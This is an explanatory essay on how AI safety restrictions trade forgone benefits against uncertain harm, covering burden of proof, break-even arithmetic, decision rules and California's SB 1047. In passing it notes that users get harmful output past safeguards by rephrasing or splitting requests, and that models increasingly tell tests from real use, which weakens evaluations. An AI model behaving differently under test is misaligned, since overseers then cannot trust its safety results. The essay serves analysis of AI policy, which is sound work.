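# Giving up AI benefits for safety: how the costs are weighed and how much evidence is required

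## What is traded when AI is restricted for safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help people write software, study, treat patients and do research. Some of these systems can also help people commit fraud, break into computers and perhaps build weapons. A safety measure is any restriction, safeguard, test, security requirement or delay meant to reduce harm from AI. Most safety measures also take something away from people who intend no harm. Forgone benefits are what people would have gained from an AI system or use that a safety measure delays, restricts or prevents. Developers and governments have to weigh forgone benefits against harm that may never happen, usually before anyone knows how likely it is.

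### One model and three options

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The model writes good code and answers biology questions at an expert's level, but after testing, the developer still doesn't know whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the governments' AI Safety Summit of 2023, says that several companies were in this position in 2025. Those companies released their models with extra safeguards, but they could also have released them without the extra safeguards or held them back.

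If the developer releases the model as it is, everyone who wants it gets full use of it immediately. The developer earns revenue and learns from users about abilities that testers missed. But much of the risk falls on other people. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because a company has less reason than society to prevent harms to third parties. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

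Releasing the model behind safeguards means training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers to detect misuse, or opening the riskiest abilities only to vetted users. Most customers lose little from these measures, but a vaccine researcher could lose a lot, because their questions can look like a weapon-maker's. Deleting the dangerous knowledge would be more thorough, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, warns that this is still technically hard to achieve and may damage good uses too much to be practical. Even with safeguards, users can sometimes extract harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

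Withholding a model from release keeps the public from misusing it, provided that nobody steals it. It also denies access to everyone who would have used the model, including programmers as well as biologists, even when only its biology capabilities raised concern. The developer risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. If that competitor's model has the same abilities, the harm may occur anyway, because a determined attacker will use the less protected system.

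A developer deciding whether to restrict an AI system can make two kinds of error. It can restrict a system that was safe, which is a false alarm, or release one that was not, which is a missed danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates both errors with antivirus software, which can block a harmless program or let a virus through. With a fixed amount of evidence, guarding more against one error makes the other more likely. Scientists normally guard more against false positives, because a false finding distorts later work. Several philosophers have argued that regulators should instead guard more against missed dangers, because wrongly believing a substance safe can be disastrous.

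Intuition about which error is worse may be unreliable. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) pointed to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss far more than one likes an equal gain. People see harm from a new technology as a loss, but they tend to overlook a cure that never arrives because its absence leaves things as they were.

### Burden and standard of evidence

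People arguing about AI rules often conflate the burden of evidence with the standard of evidence, though the two can vary separately. The burden is the duty to produce evidence, and it falls on whoever wants to depart from the default decision. The standard is how strong that evidence must be to change the default.

In the United States, a new medicine stays off the market until its maker satisfies the Food and Drug Administration, so the burden of proof is on the company. Companies can release ordinary consumer software, such as a calendar or photo editor, without permission, and anyone who thinks a program is harmful has to make the case against it, usually after the damage is done. AI models have mostly been treated like software. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that risk management was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices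 into legal duties. Victims could sue under existing law, but they would often struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a common misreading that a developer who bears the burden of proof must show safety with certainty. The developer has to show it only up to some threshold, just as an opponent under the reverse rule would have to show harm up to some threshold. How strict a system is therefore depends on more than who bears the burden. An agency that may halt a release on reasonable suspicion can be stricter than a licensing office that accepts any well-presented set of test results.

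The burden of proof affects who looks for evidence. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a company that may sell until somebody proves harm can be better off not studying it. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, by the legal scholar Sachs (2011), uses American chemicals law as a cautionary example. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. The same reasoning applies with some force to AI, since developers know what data they trained on and how their models did in internal tests, and outsiders often don't. This is a reason to place at least part of the burden on developers, even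 if AI is not especially dangerous.

In the usual proposal, a developer would hand over a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, from which it spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise building. Shah and colleagues describe two versions for AI misuse. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If the model has that ability, the developer can argue that its safeguards proved hard enough to break even for testers with advantages that real attackers would lack.

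Neither argument comes close to the standard of evidence a nuclear regulator expects. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety. Holding developers to a nuclear regulator's standard would therefore, for now, work much like a ban. But if governments had to meet an equally high standard before they can restrict AI, developers would in effect have blanket permission, because strong evidence of a harm that has not yet happened is just as hard to get. When evidence is thin on both sides, the side that has to prove its case loses, which is why so much of the argument is about what should happen by default.

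Some proposals soften the all-or-nothing effect. Sunstein suggested matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence controls. The economist Alan Randall put a similar idea as a formula, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, invoke a remedy more potent than R. Randall would accept a lower E when the remedy is likely to produce knowledge, so a staged release that generates data would need weaker evidence than a prohibition that doesn't. Another proposal splits the burden between those who want a restriction, who must bring some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and those who want approval, who must supply information about the product.

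### The evidence dilemma

All these schemes assume that someone can wait for evidence or gather it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. AI abilities change from month to month, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Legislation makes both problems worse because a major law typically takes years to draft and put into effect, and AI will have changed by then.

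Shah and colleagues argue that, for most risks, an AI developer should take some precautions but rely mainly on "observe and mitigate", which means deploying in stages, watching for problems and tightening safeguards where problems appear. They think early measures often reduce benefits without a matching reduction in harm. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains and no loss of safety. The example offers limited support, because American deregulation in 1978 removed controls on fares and routes but left the safety rules in place.

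They make an exception for severe harm, which they define as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Human extinction qualifies, a self-driving car crash does not, and they write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide where the line falls in between. Nobody can wait to observe such an event and then mitigate it. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But such precautions rest on limited evidence, and they may turn out to be unworkable, disproportionate or unnecessary.

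Shah and colleagues propose preparing now for dangers that could follow from foreseeable improvements in AI, and deferring more speculative ones, such as the novel risks of superintelligence, until there is more evidence. Deferring is safe only if warning comes in time. They argue that it will, because general abilities rarely jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. They accept that progress could speed up sharply in calendar time, so they add the condition that safety research must speed up in parallel. If it falls behind, deferral becomes the waiting they had ruled out for severe harms.

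Shah and colleagues write in the same paper that "it is easy to achieve safety if that is the only goal to pursue," which is why they also consider benefits. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), illustrated by a system that matches or beats 99 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Never building AGI would prevent any harm from it, but the world would also go without the higher living standards, better healthcare and faster science that they expect it to bring. They believe that these benefits outweigh the risks, given appropriate precautions, and they aim to block misuse while leaving beneficial uses of the same abilities open. Google DeepMind has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Even so, when a safety measure appears to have no downside, the benefits it gives up have usually been left out.

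### The precautionary principle

A version of this argument has gone on in environmental law for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The standard text for its weak form is the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures. Limiting this to cost-effective measures leaves room to count forgone benefits as a cost. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to AI. They concede that scientists disagree on the probability of human extinction from AI, but argue that international law still obliges states to reduce the risk.

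Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof, as scientists, lawyers and activists declared at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Applied to AI, this means that a developer could not release a system until it had shown that the system is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes institutions modelled partly on those that govern nuclear technology, suggests that governments could in time require approval even before a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Governments already require approval for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Under the proposal, training should not go ahead without assurance that the risks are low enough.

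Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which he considers close to a truism. He objects that the strong form ignores the harm done by delay, and that it forbids everything once this harm is counted. His best-known example is the "drug lag". A regulator that demands very extensive testing protects patients from bad medicines, but it also keeps good medicines from patients who need them, and some of those patients die. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to use more coal. Since avoiding one risk exposes people to another, a rule that only requires avoiding risk gives regulators no way to choose between them.

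Sachs replies that the strong precautionary principle, properly stated, creates a presumption that a company can overcome. FDA review has long worked this way without causing paralysis. A legislature could even build forgone benefits into the test by asking the company to prove that its product's benefits outweigh its harms. This answers the objection that strong precaution must ignore benefits. It does less to address the drug lag, since people still go without the product while the company assembles its proof.

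Delaying a restriction can also cause harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws on pandemics, where harm multiplies and late intervention can cost orders of magnitude more than early intervention. When harm grows this way, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution. It is uncertain whether harm from AI would multiply like this, and the answer probably depends on the kind of harm. Deciding such a case requires numerical estimates, or at least a break-even probability, which is the chance of harm at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost.

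### Two opposed claims

These disputes rest on two claims about who should bear the burden of proof. One is that giving up benefits requires strong evidence of harm. Close to a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, and a restriction takes something from them now, while the harm it prevents may be conjecture. Rules based on guesswork are hard to remove. If nobody can yet meet the standard for showing safety, requiring developers to meet it is a ban, and people who want a ban should have to argue for it openly. Much of the political fight over SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, was about this demand for evidence.

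The other claim is that imposing risk requires strong evidence of safety. The people who would suffer from a missed danger mostly did not choose the risk and will not share in the profits. The developer made the system, knows the most about it and is best placed to test it. Society can often recover from a false alarm by lifting the restriction, but it cannot recall a published model or undo a catastrophe. Defenders of the first claim answer that delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

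## Methods for weighing forgone benefits against uncertain harm

Whoever bears the burden of evidence, somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Simple arithmetic shows what that depends on.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety measure gives up benefits worth B, whatever happens, and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. The expected loss without the measure is pL, so the measure is worth taking when pL is greater than B, or equivalently when p is greater than B/L. This ratio is called the break-even probability. A decision-maker doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below B/L.

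In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model and is considering holding it back for three months, which would cost the developer and its users $2 billion. There is a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and if it is, releasing it before defences are ready would cause a $500 billion loss. After three months, the defences will have removed the danger. Releasing now has an expected cost of $5 billion (1 percent of $500 billion), while holding costs $2 billion. The developer should hold, because the 1 percent chance of danger is above the break-even probability of 0.4 percent (2/500).

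The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the loss would be $50 billion, the break-even probability rises to 4 percent and the developer should release the model. If a rival's model would cause half of the harm anyway, the release adds only $250 billion of harm and the break-even probability doubles to 0.8 percent. It also doubles if the defences will stop only half of the harm.

B and L must be in the same unit, usually money. Where lives are at stake, economists convert them using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. This conversion fails for extinction because nobody agrees on L. If L has no upper limit, B/L falls to zero, and any probability of extinction above zero justifies giving up any benefit. The calculation also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion, although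 people who buy insurance routinely pay extra to avoid such gambles.

### How sure a developer has to be

The same threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. A false alarm costs B, and a missed danger costs L − B because the loss happens but the developer avoids the cost of holding. Holding is better when p(L − B) exceeds (1 − p)B, which simplifies to p > B/L. In the example, a missed danger costs $498 billion and a false alarm $2 billion, so the developer should release only if it is at least 99.6 percent sure that the model is safe.

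The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians often use a 5 percent significance level, which means accepting a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect, but nothing in statistics requires that particular level. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and why they hadn't required a higher one.

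Some of Rudner's opponents held that a scientist should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act on it. He replied that reporting a probability of p already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. That reply seems a little hasty, since a scientist can report a range and say how uncertain it is. But AI testers can't easily avoid the problem he raised, because someone has to choose the test score that triggers an alarm, and that choice sets the balance between false alarms and missed dangers.

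Philosophers now discuss this as inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* cites Douglas, who wrote in 2009 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error "and set burdens of proof accordingly." She is mostly referring to the standard of evidence. The arithmetic also supports Sunstein's proposal to match the response to the evidence. A safeguard that costs $20 million and prevents the same $500 billion loss breaks even at a probability of 0.004 percent, a hundredth of the threshold for the three-month hold.

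### Break-even analysis in American regulation

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends break-even analysis in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on comparing the costs and benefits of proposed rules. When agencies cannot quantify an important benefit, the 2003 version has them ask how small that benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

OMB issued a new version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order of 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

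The version matters most for distant harms. In 2003 OMB told agencies to discount future costs and benefits at 3 and 7 percent a year, and in 2023 it lowered the main rate to 2 percent. If the $500 billion loss in the example came thirty years from now, its present value would be about $276 billion at 2 percent but only about $66 billion at 7 percent. The break-even probability would be 0.7 percent at the lower rate and 3 percent at the higher one, so a 1 percent risk would justify the hold only at the lower rate.

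Under the same executive order, a rule could pass the break-even test and still have to wait until the agency found savings elsewhere. The order required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and to bring the total incremental cost of new regulations finalised in fiscal year 2025 to well below zero. Regulations on national security were exempt. Many decisions about AI also fall outside Circular A-4, because it doesn't bind legislators or companies.

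Break-even analysis works best when the possible costs and benefits fall within known limits. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The likelihood of each figure in that range is unknown, but the rule should go ahead because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, regulators should not ban a technology, such as certain uses of AI, if its costs are $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion.

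Break-even analysis gives a clear answer when the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the threshold. In the invented example, the threshold is a 0.4 percent chance of danger, so experts whose estimates run from 0.5 to 3 percent can agree to hold the model without settling their differences. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 3 percent, the range includes the threshold and the analysis gives no answer. Sunstein's example of a case where the method fails is a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or far higher, with no probabilities for any of these values.

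### What a test is worth

When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can gather more. Suppose it withholds the model for one month to run a test. That month costs a third of $2 billion, or about $0.67 billion. If the model passes, the developer releases it. If the model fails, the developer withholds it for the other two months, which costs another $1.33 billion.

With a perfect test, the further cost applies only to the 1 percent of models that are dangerous, so the expected cost is $0.67 billion plus 1 percent of $1.33 billion, or about $0.68 billion. The best plan without a test was the three-month hold at $2 billion, so the test saves about $1.32 billion. This saving is the value of information, the amount a decision is expected to improve if a test or study is done first. It is also the most the developer should pay for the test, on top of the cost of the delay.

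Real tests make mistakes, so suppose this one catches 80 percent of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. The chance of an alarm is then 10.7 percent, which adds $0.14 billion in expected costs from holding the model longer. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 0.2 percent, which adds $1 billion in expected loss. Including the cost of the month's delay, the total is about $1.81 billion, and the value of information falls from $1.32 billion to $0.19 billion.

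| Plan | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Hold for three months | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Perfect one-month test, then decide | $0.68 billion | $2 billion |
| Test with 80% caught and 10% false alarms, then decide | $1.81 billion | about $501 billion |

More than nine in ten of this test's alarms would be false, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. But an alarm still raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent, far above the break-even probability, so the developer should act on it.

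A clean result lowers the probability of danger to 0.22 percent. By then the remaining hold costs only $1.33 billion, which lowers the break-even probability to 0.27 percent, so releasing the model is only slightly better than holding it. If the test catches fewer than about 76 percent of dangerous models, the probability of danger after a clean result stays above 0.27 percent. The developer should then hold the model whatever the result, so the test has no value. The same is true if the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags more than about 24 percent of safe ones.

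A test's value also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. The 80 percent test is worth running only if the developer's initial estimate of the chance of danger is between about 0.2 and 1.2 percent. Below that range the developer should release the model without testing, and above it the developer should hold the model without testing. Someone already convinced that a model is very dangerous, or almost certainly safe, can therefore reasonably decline a test that someone less certain would run.

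The catch rate is the hardest input to measure. Testers can count false alarms on models that everyone agrees are harmless, but they have few models known to be catastrophically dangerous on which to count misses. Models that can distinguish a test from real use also lower the catch rate by an unknown amount. In the example, the test's whole value depends on whether it catches 80 percent of dangerous models or 75 percent, and probably no one could measure that difference.

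### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, since new information helps only those who can still act on it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits this value when it compares an irreversible step with its alternative using today's best estimates. Arrow and Fisher considered development that destroys a natural area. A government that waits can still build later if the case for building improves, but it can't undo the destruction once it builds. It should therefore hesitate somewhat more than the average estimates suggest, even if it is not averse to risk.

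In the invented example, suppose the chance of danger is 0.3 percent, which is below the break-even probability of 0.4 percent. Releasing now has an expected cost of $1.5 billion and holding for three months costs $2 billion, so a developer who considers only those two plans will release. But if a perfect test result will arrive in a month, waiting for it has an expected cost of only about $0.67 billion. Waiting a month is then better than releasing immediately if the chance of danger is above about 0.13 percent.

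*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same logic to firms deciding whether to adopt AI. In the model, a firm can deploy at once, wait to see how far the technology advances, or run a limited pilot. When uncertainty about the technology increases but the average stays the same, waiting becomes more attractive and the value of deploying at once does not change. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. Committing now is worth nothing on average, while waiting is worth $5 million, because the firm will invest only if the news is good. If the possible gain and loss both rise to $50 million, waiting is worth $25 million and committing now is still worth nothing.

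Tewari, an investor, wasn't writing about safety, and two of his assumptions matter when the argument is applied to a developer releasing a model. He leaves out competition, so no rival takes the firm's market while it waits, and he assumes the firm can abandon a pilot and lose only what the pilot cost. A release to a small group of vetted users resembles such a pilot only if nothing catastrophic can happen while it runs, and an open-weight release can't work as a pilot.

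The loss of benefits can also be irreversible. Deaths that a delay causes belong in the calculation, but they don't by themselves create option value, which depends on whether a decision today rules out a different decision later. A short delay still allows a later release. A ban that no legislature would later repeal might prevent one, as might a delay so long that the research team breaks up. In those cases the argument of Arrow, Fisher and Henry counts against the restriction.

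In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision to regulate while they gather data, but warns that both the delay and the research have costs. Sunstein adds that an agency that wants to wait because it lacks information usually cannot calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, for the same reason.

### Maximin

All of these methods need a probability, or at least limits on one. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Some people think the risk of an AI catastrophe is like this.

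One old suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, since by assumption nobody has a reason to think them equally likely. The result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A developer who lists "dangerous" and "safe" gets a 50 percent chance of danger, but one who lists nine kinds of attack alongside "safe" gets 90 percent.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. In the invented example, the worst outcome of release is a $500 billion loss and the worst outcome of holding is a $2 billion loss, so the developer holds. It would hold even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. It would also reject the 80 percent test, because a dangerous model might slip through, even though testing has the lower expected cost. A perfect test only ties with holding, since the worst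 case for both is a $2 billion loss.

According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes possible under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chance of being shot is unknown, risking it for an extra $50 looks foolhardy. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, since otherwise policy would have to guard against any catastrophe someone can imagine.

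An AI catastrophe probably meets the credibility condition. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Rawls's condition about gains is much harder to meet. Gardiner's chooser gives up only $50, but people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about what they would give up. The case for maximin is therefore stronger for a short delay than for a long ban, and stronger for people who expect modest benefits.

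In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. Two are that the worst cases are fairly likely, or that they are so bad that eliminating them is worthwhile even at a low probability. Ordinary expected-value reasoning would recommend the same measures in those cases, so maximin adds nothing. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where the very worst outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Even then, he sees a difficulty if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would mean losing very large gains. New technologies sometimes offer a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, which he calls a miracle. He suggests that miracles may be the mirror image of worst cases.

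Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle, that avoiding one risk may create another, also applies to maximin. A government that halts AI development at home might leave the most capable systems to a less careful country. If the worst case there could also be catastrophic, comparing worst cases no longer shows which course is safer.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, gives more weight to missed gains. Regret here means the difference between what a choice brings and what the best choice would have brought, given how things turned out. The decision-maker works out the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

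In the invented example, releasing a dangerous model costs $500 billion and holding it costs $2 billion, so the regret from releasing it is $498 billion. The regret from holding a safe model is $2 billion. To minimize its largest possible regret, the developer should hold the model, as it should under maximin.

Maximin and minimax regret lead to different decisions when the forgone benefits are large. In a modified version of the example, a safe model would bring a gain of $600 billion, which a hold would forfeit for good, while a dangerous model would bring no gain and a loss of $500 billion. Holding leaves the world as it is in both cases. A developer following maximin would hold, because the worst outcome of holding is no change and the worst outcome of releasing is a $500 billion loss. A developer following minimax regret would release, because missing a $600 billion gain would be a greater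 regret than suffering a $500 billion loss.

Minimax regret requires a monetary value for every outcome, including gains that may be pure speculation. Raising the imagined gain from $400 billion to $600 billion flips the recommendation from hold to release, even though the gain is no more likely. The rule also has a well-known logical defect, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the largest regrets of the other options and so change which of them ranks best.

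### Fixed risk limits

Engineers who build dangerous systems often work to a risk limit set in advance, and a system that exceeds it doesn't operate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people normally accept in everyday life. He wanted designers to aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

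A limit of this kind covers individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a given year. Engineers also limit societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people. The difference is large for catastrophes. If an event that would kill 1 percent of humanity has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, each person's annual risk of dying from it is one in 10,000, which is at Starr's upper bound. An individual limit alone would therefore allow a 1 percent chance every year of some 80 million deaths.

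Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation highly critical of the AI industry, argue that AI policy has abandoned this tradition. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it to accept. No legislature or international body has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West write that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set the tolerances themselves, and have justified loose ones by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. They object especially to the use of general-purpose models in military systems and critical infrastructure. The AI Now Institute wants military and safety-critical AI to meet the same standards as other technologies used in those settings.

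Khlaaf and Myers West have a strong objection to companies setting their own limits, since a company that does so is choosing how much risk other people will bear. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker as a practical guide, because a limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a valve fails and calculate the risk from there, but nobody can yet assess general-purpose models this way, so a strict limit would amount to a ban. Khlaaf and Myers West would accept that result for weapons and power grids, where they think established principles would rule out many current systems, but it is harder to defend for a program that drafts emails.

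A fixed limit can also leave out the cost of compliance. Suppose a regulator forbids any release with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion loss. If the model in the example had a 0.05 percent chance of being dangerous, the limit would require a hold costing $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.25 billion. Some people would accept that cost to have a rule that a company can't avoid by argument, because a company doing its own cost-benefit analysis can usually find large benefits to include.

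### Getting probabilities from scenarios

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a method for frontier AI similar to one used in the US terrorism insurance programme. The government sends insurers hypothetical attacks and asks how much they would have to pay, so they must estimate losses from events that have never happened. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind direction.

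AI arguably presents a deeper problem than unknown probabilities. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage is and how serious it is, and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms, so analysts who rely on past events will miss them.

In their scheme, one team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive the combined estimates, and the process repeats to identify more harms that no one had imagined. The scheme uses a standard insurance model in which catastrophes occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. In its simplest form, the expected loss over a year is the average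 number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss. This is the same p × L calculation, with better documentation for p.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent, so that the people who invent a disaster scenario don't also judge how likely it is. They expect the method to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because a vague fear of catastrophe is easy to hold, but an underwriter can question each step of a specific story. The detail could also increase alarm, however, because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though it can't be.

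The precedent from terrorism insurance supports asking insurers how large a loss would be, but not how likely it is. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked to estimate their losses if the bomb went off, not the probability that it would. Underwriters have experience pricing buildings and business interruption, but they have no record of successful forecasts about AI catastrophes that anyone could use to check their probabilities.

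The total also depends on how many scenarios the writers think of. Suppose they describe five ways the model in the invented example could cause its $500 billion loss, and the underwriters give each a 0.1 percent chance. If no two can happen together, the total is 0.5 percent, which is above the break-even probability of 0.4 percent, so the developer should hold the release. If the writers had described only three, the total would have been 0.3 percent and the developer would have released the model.

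Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. Carpenter and colleagues mention a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, some with a language model's help. The model made little difference to the plans. But the result applied to the models of that time, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have found a deadlier plan or another way to use a model for mass harm.

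## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the demand for evidence of harm

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). California's legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters and opponents mostly disagreed about whether a state should impose safety duties on AI developers before it has evidence that advanced models cause serious harm, and they rarely argued about break-even probabilities.

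### What the bill required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million to further train a covered model.

SB 1047 targeted "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Damage on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill therefore covered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

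Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. The bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also required yearly independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

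Under SB 1047, no agency would have licensed models. The developer would have had to produce evidence about its own model, but the attorney general would have had to show in court that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of its rivals. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

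Supporters thought the bill was modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), signed by two pioneers of modern AI, a legal scholar and a computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the bill did not require any particular safety technique, and that start-ups with nine-figure computing budgets can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

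### What opponents expected California to lose

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, sent Wiener a letter on 7 August 2024, much of it about open-weight models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies give them away, and Lofgren expected the bigger companies to stop if the law held them liable for what other people did with their models. She also expected the shutdown requirement to deter entrepreneurs, who would not build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Some companies might incorporate in another state or decline to release models in California.

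The shutdown rule in the bill's final text covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so the worry about shutdowns was too broad, at least for that version. A shutdown would not have affected a start-up running a downloaded copy on its own machines. It could have cut off a start-up that used the model through the developer's servers, but such a customer already depends on the developer to keep the service running.

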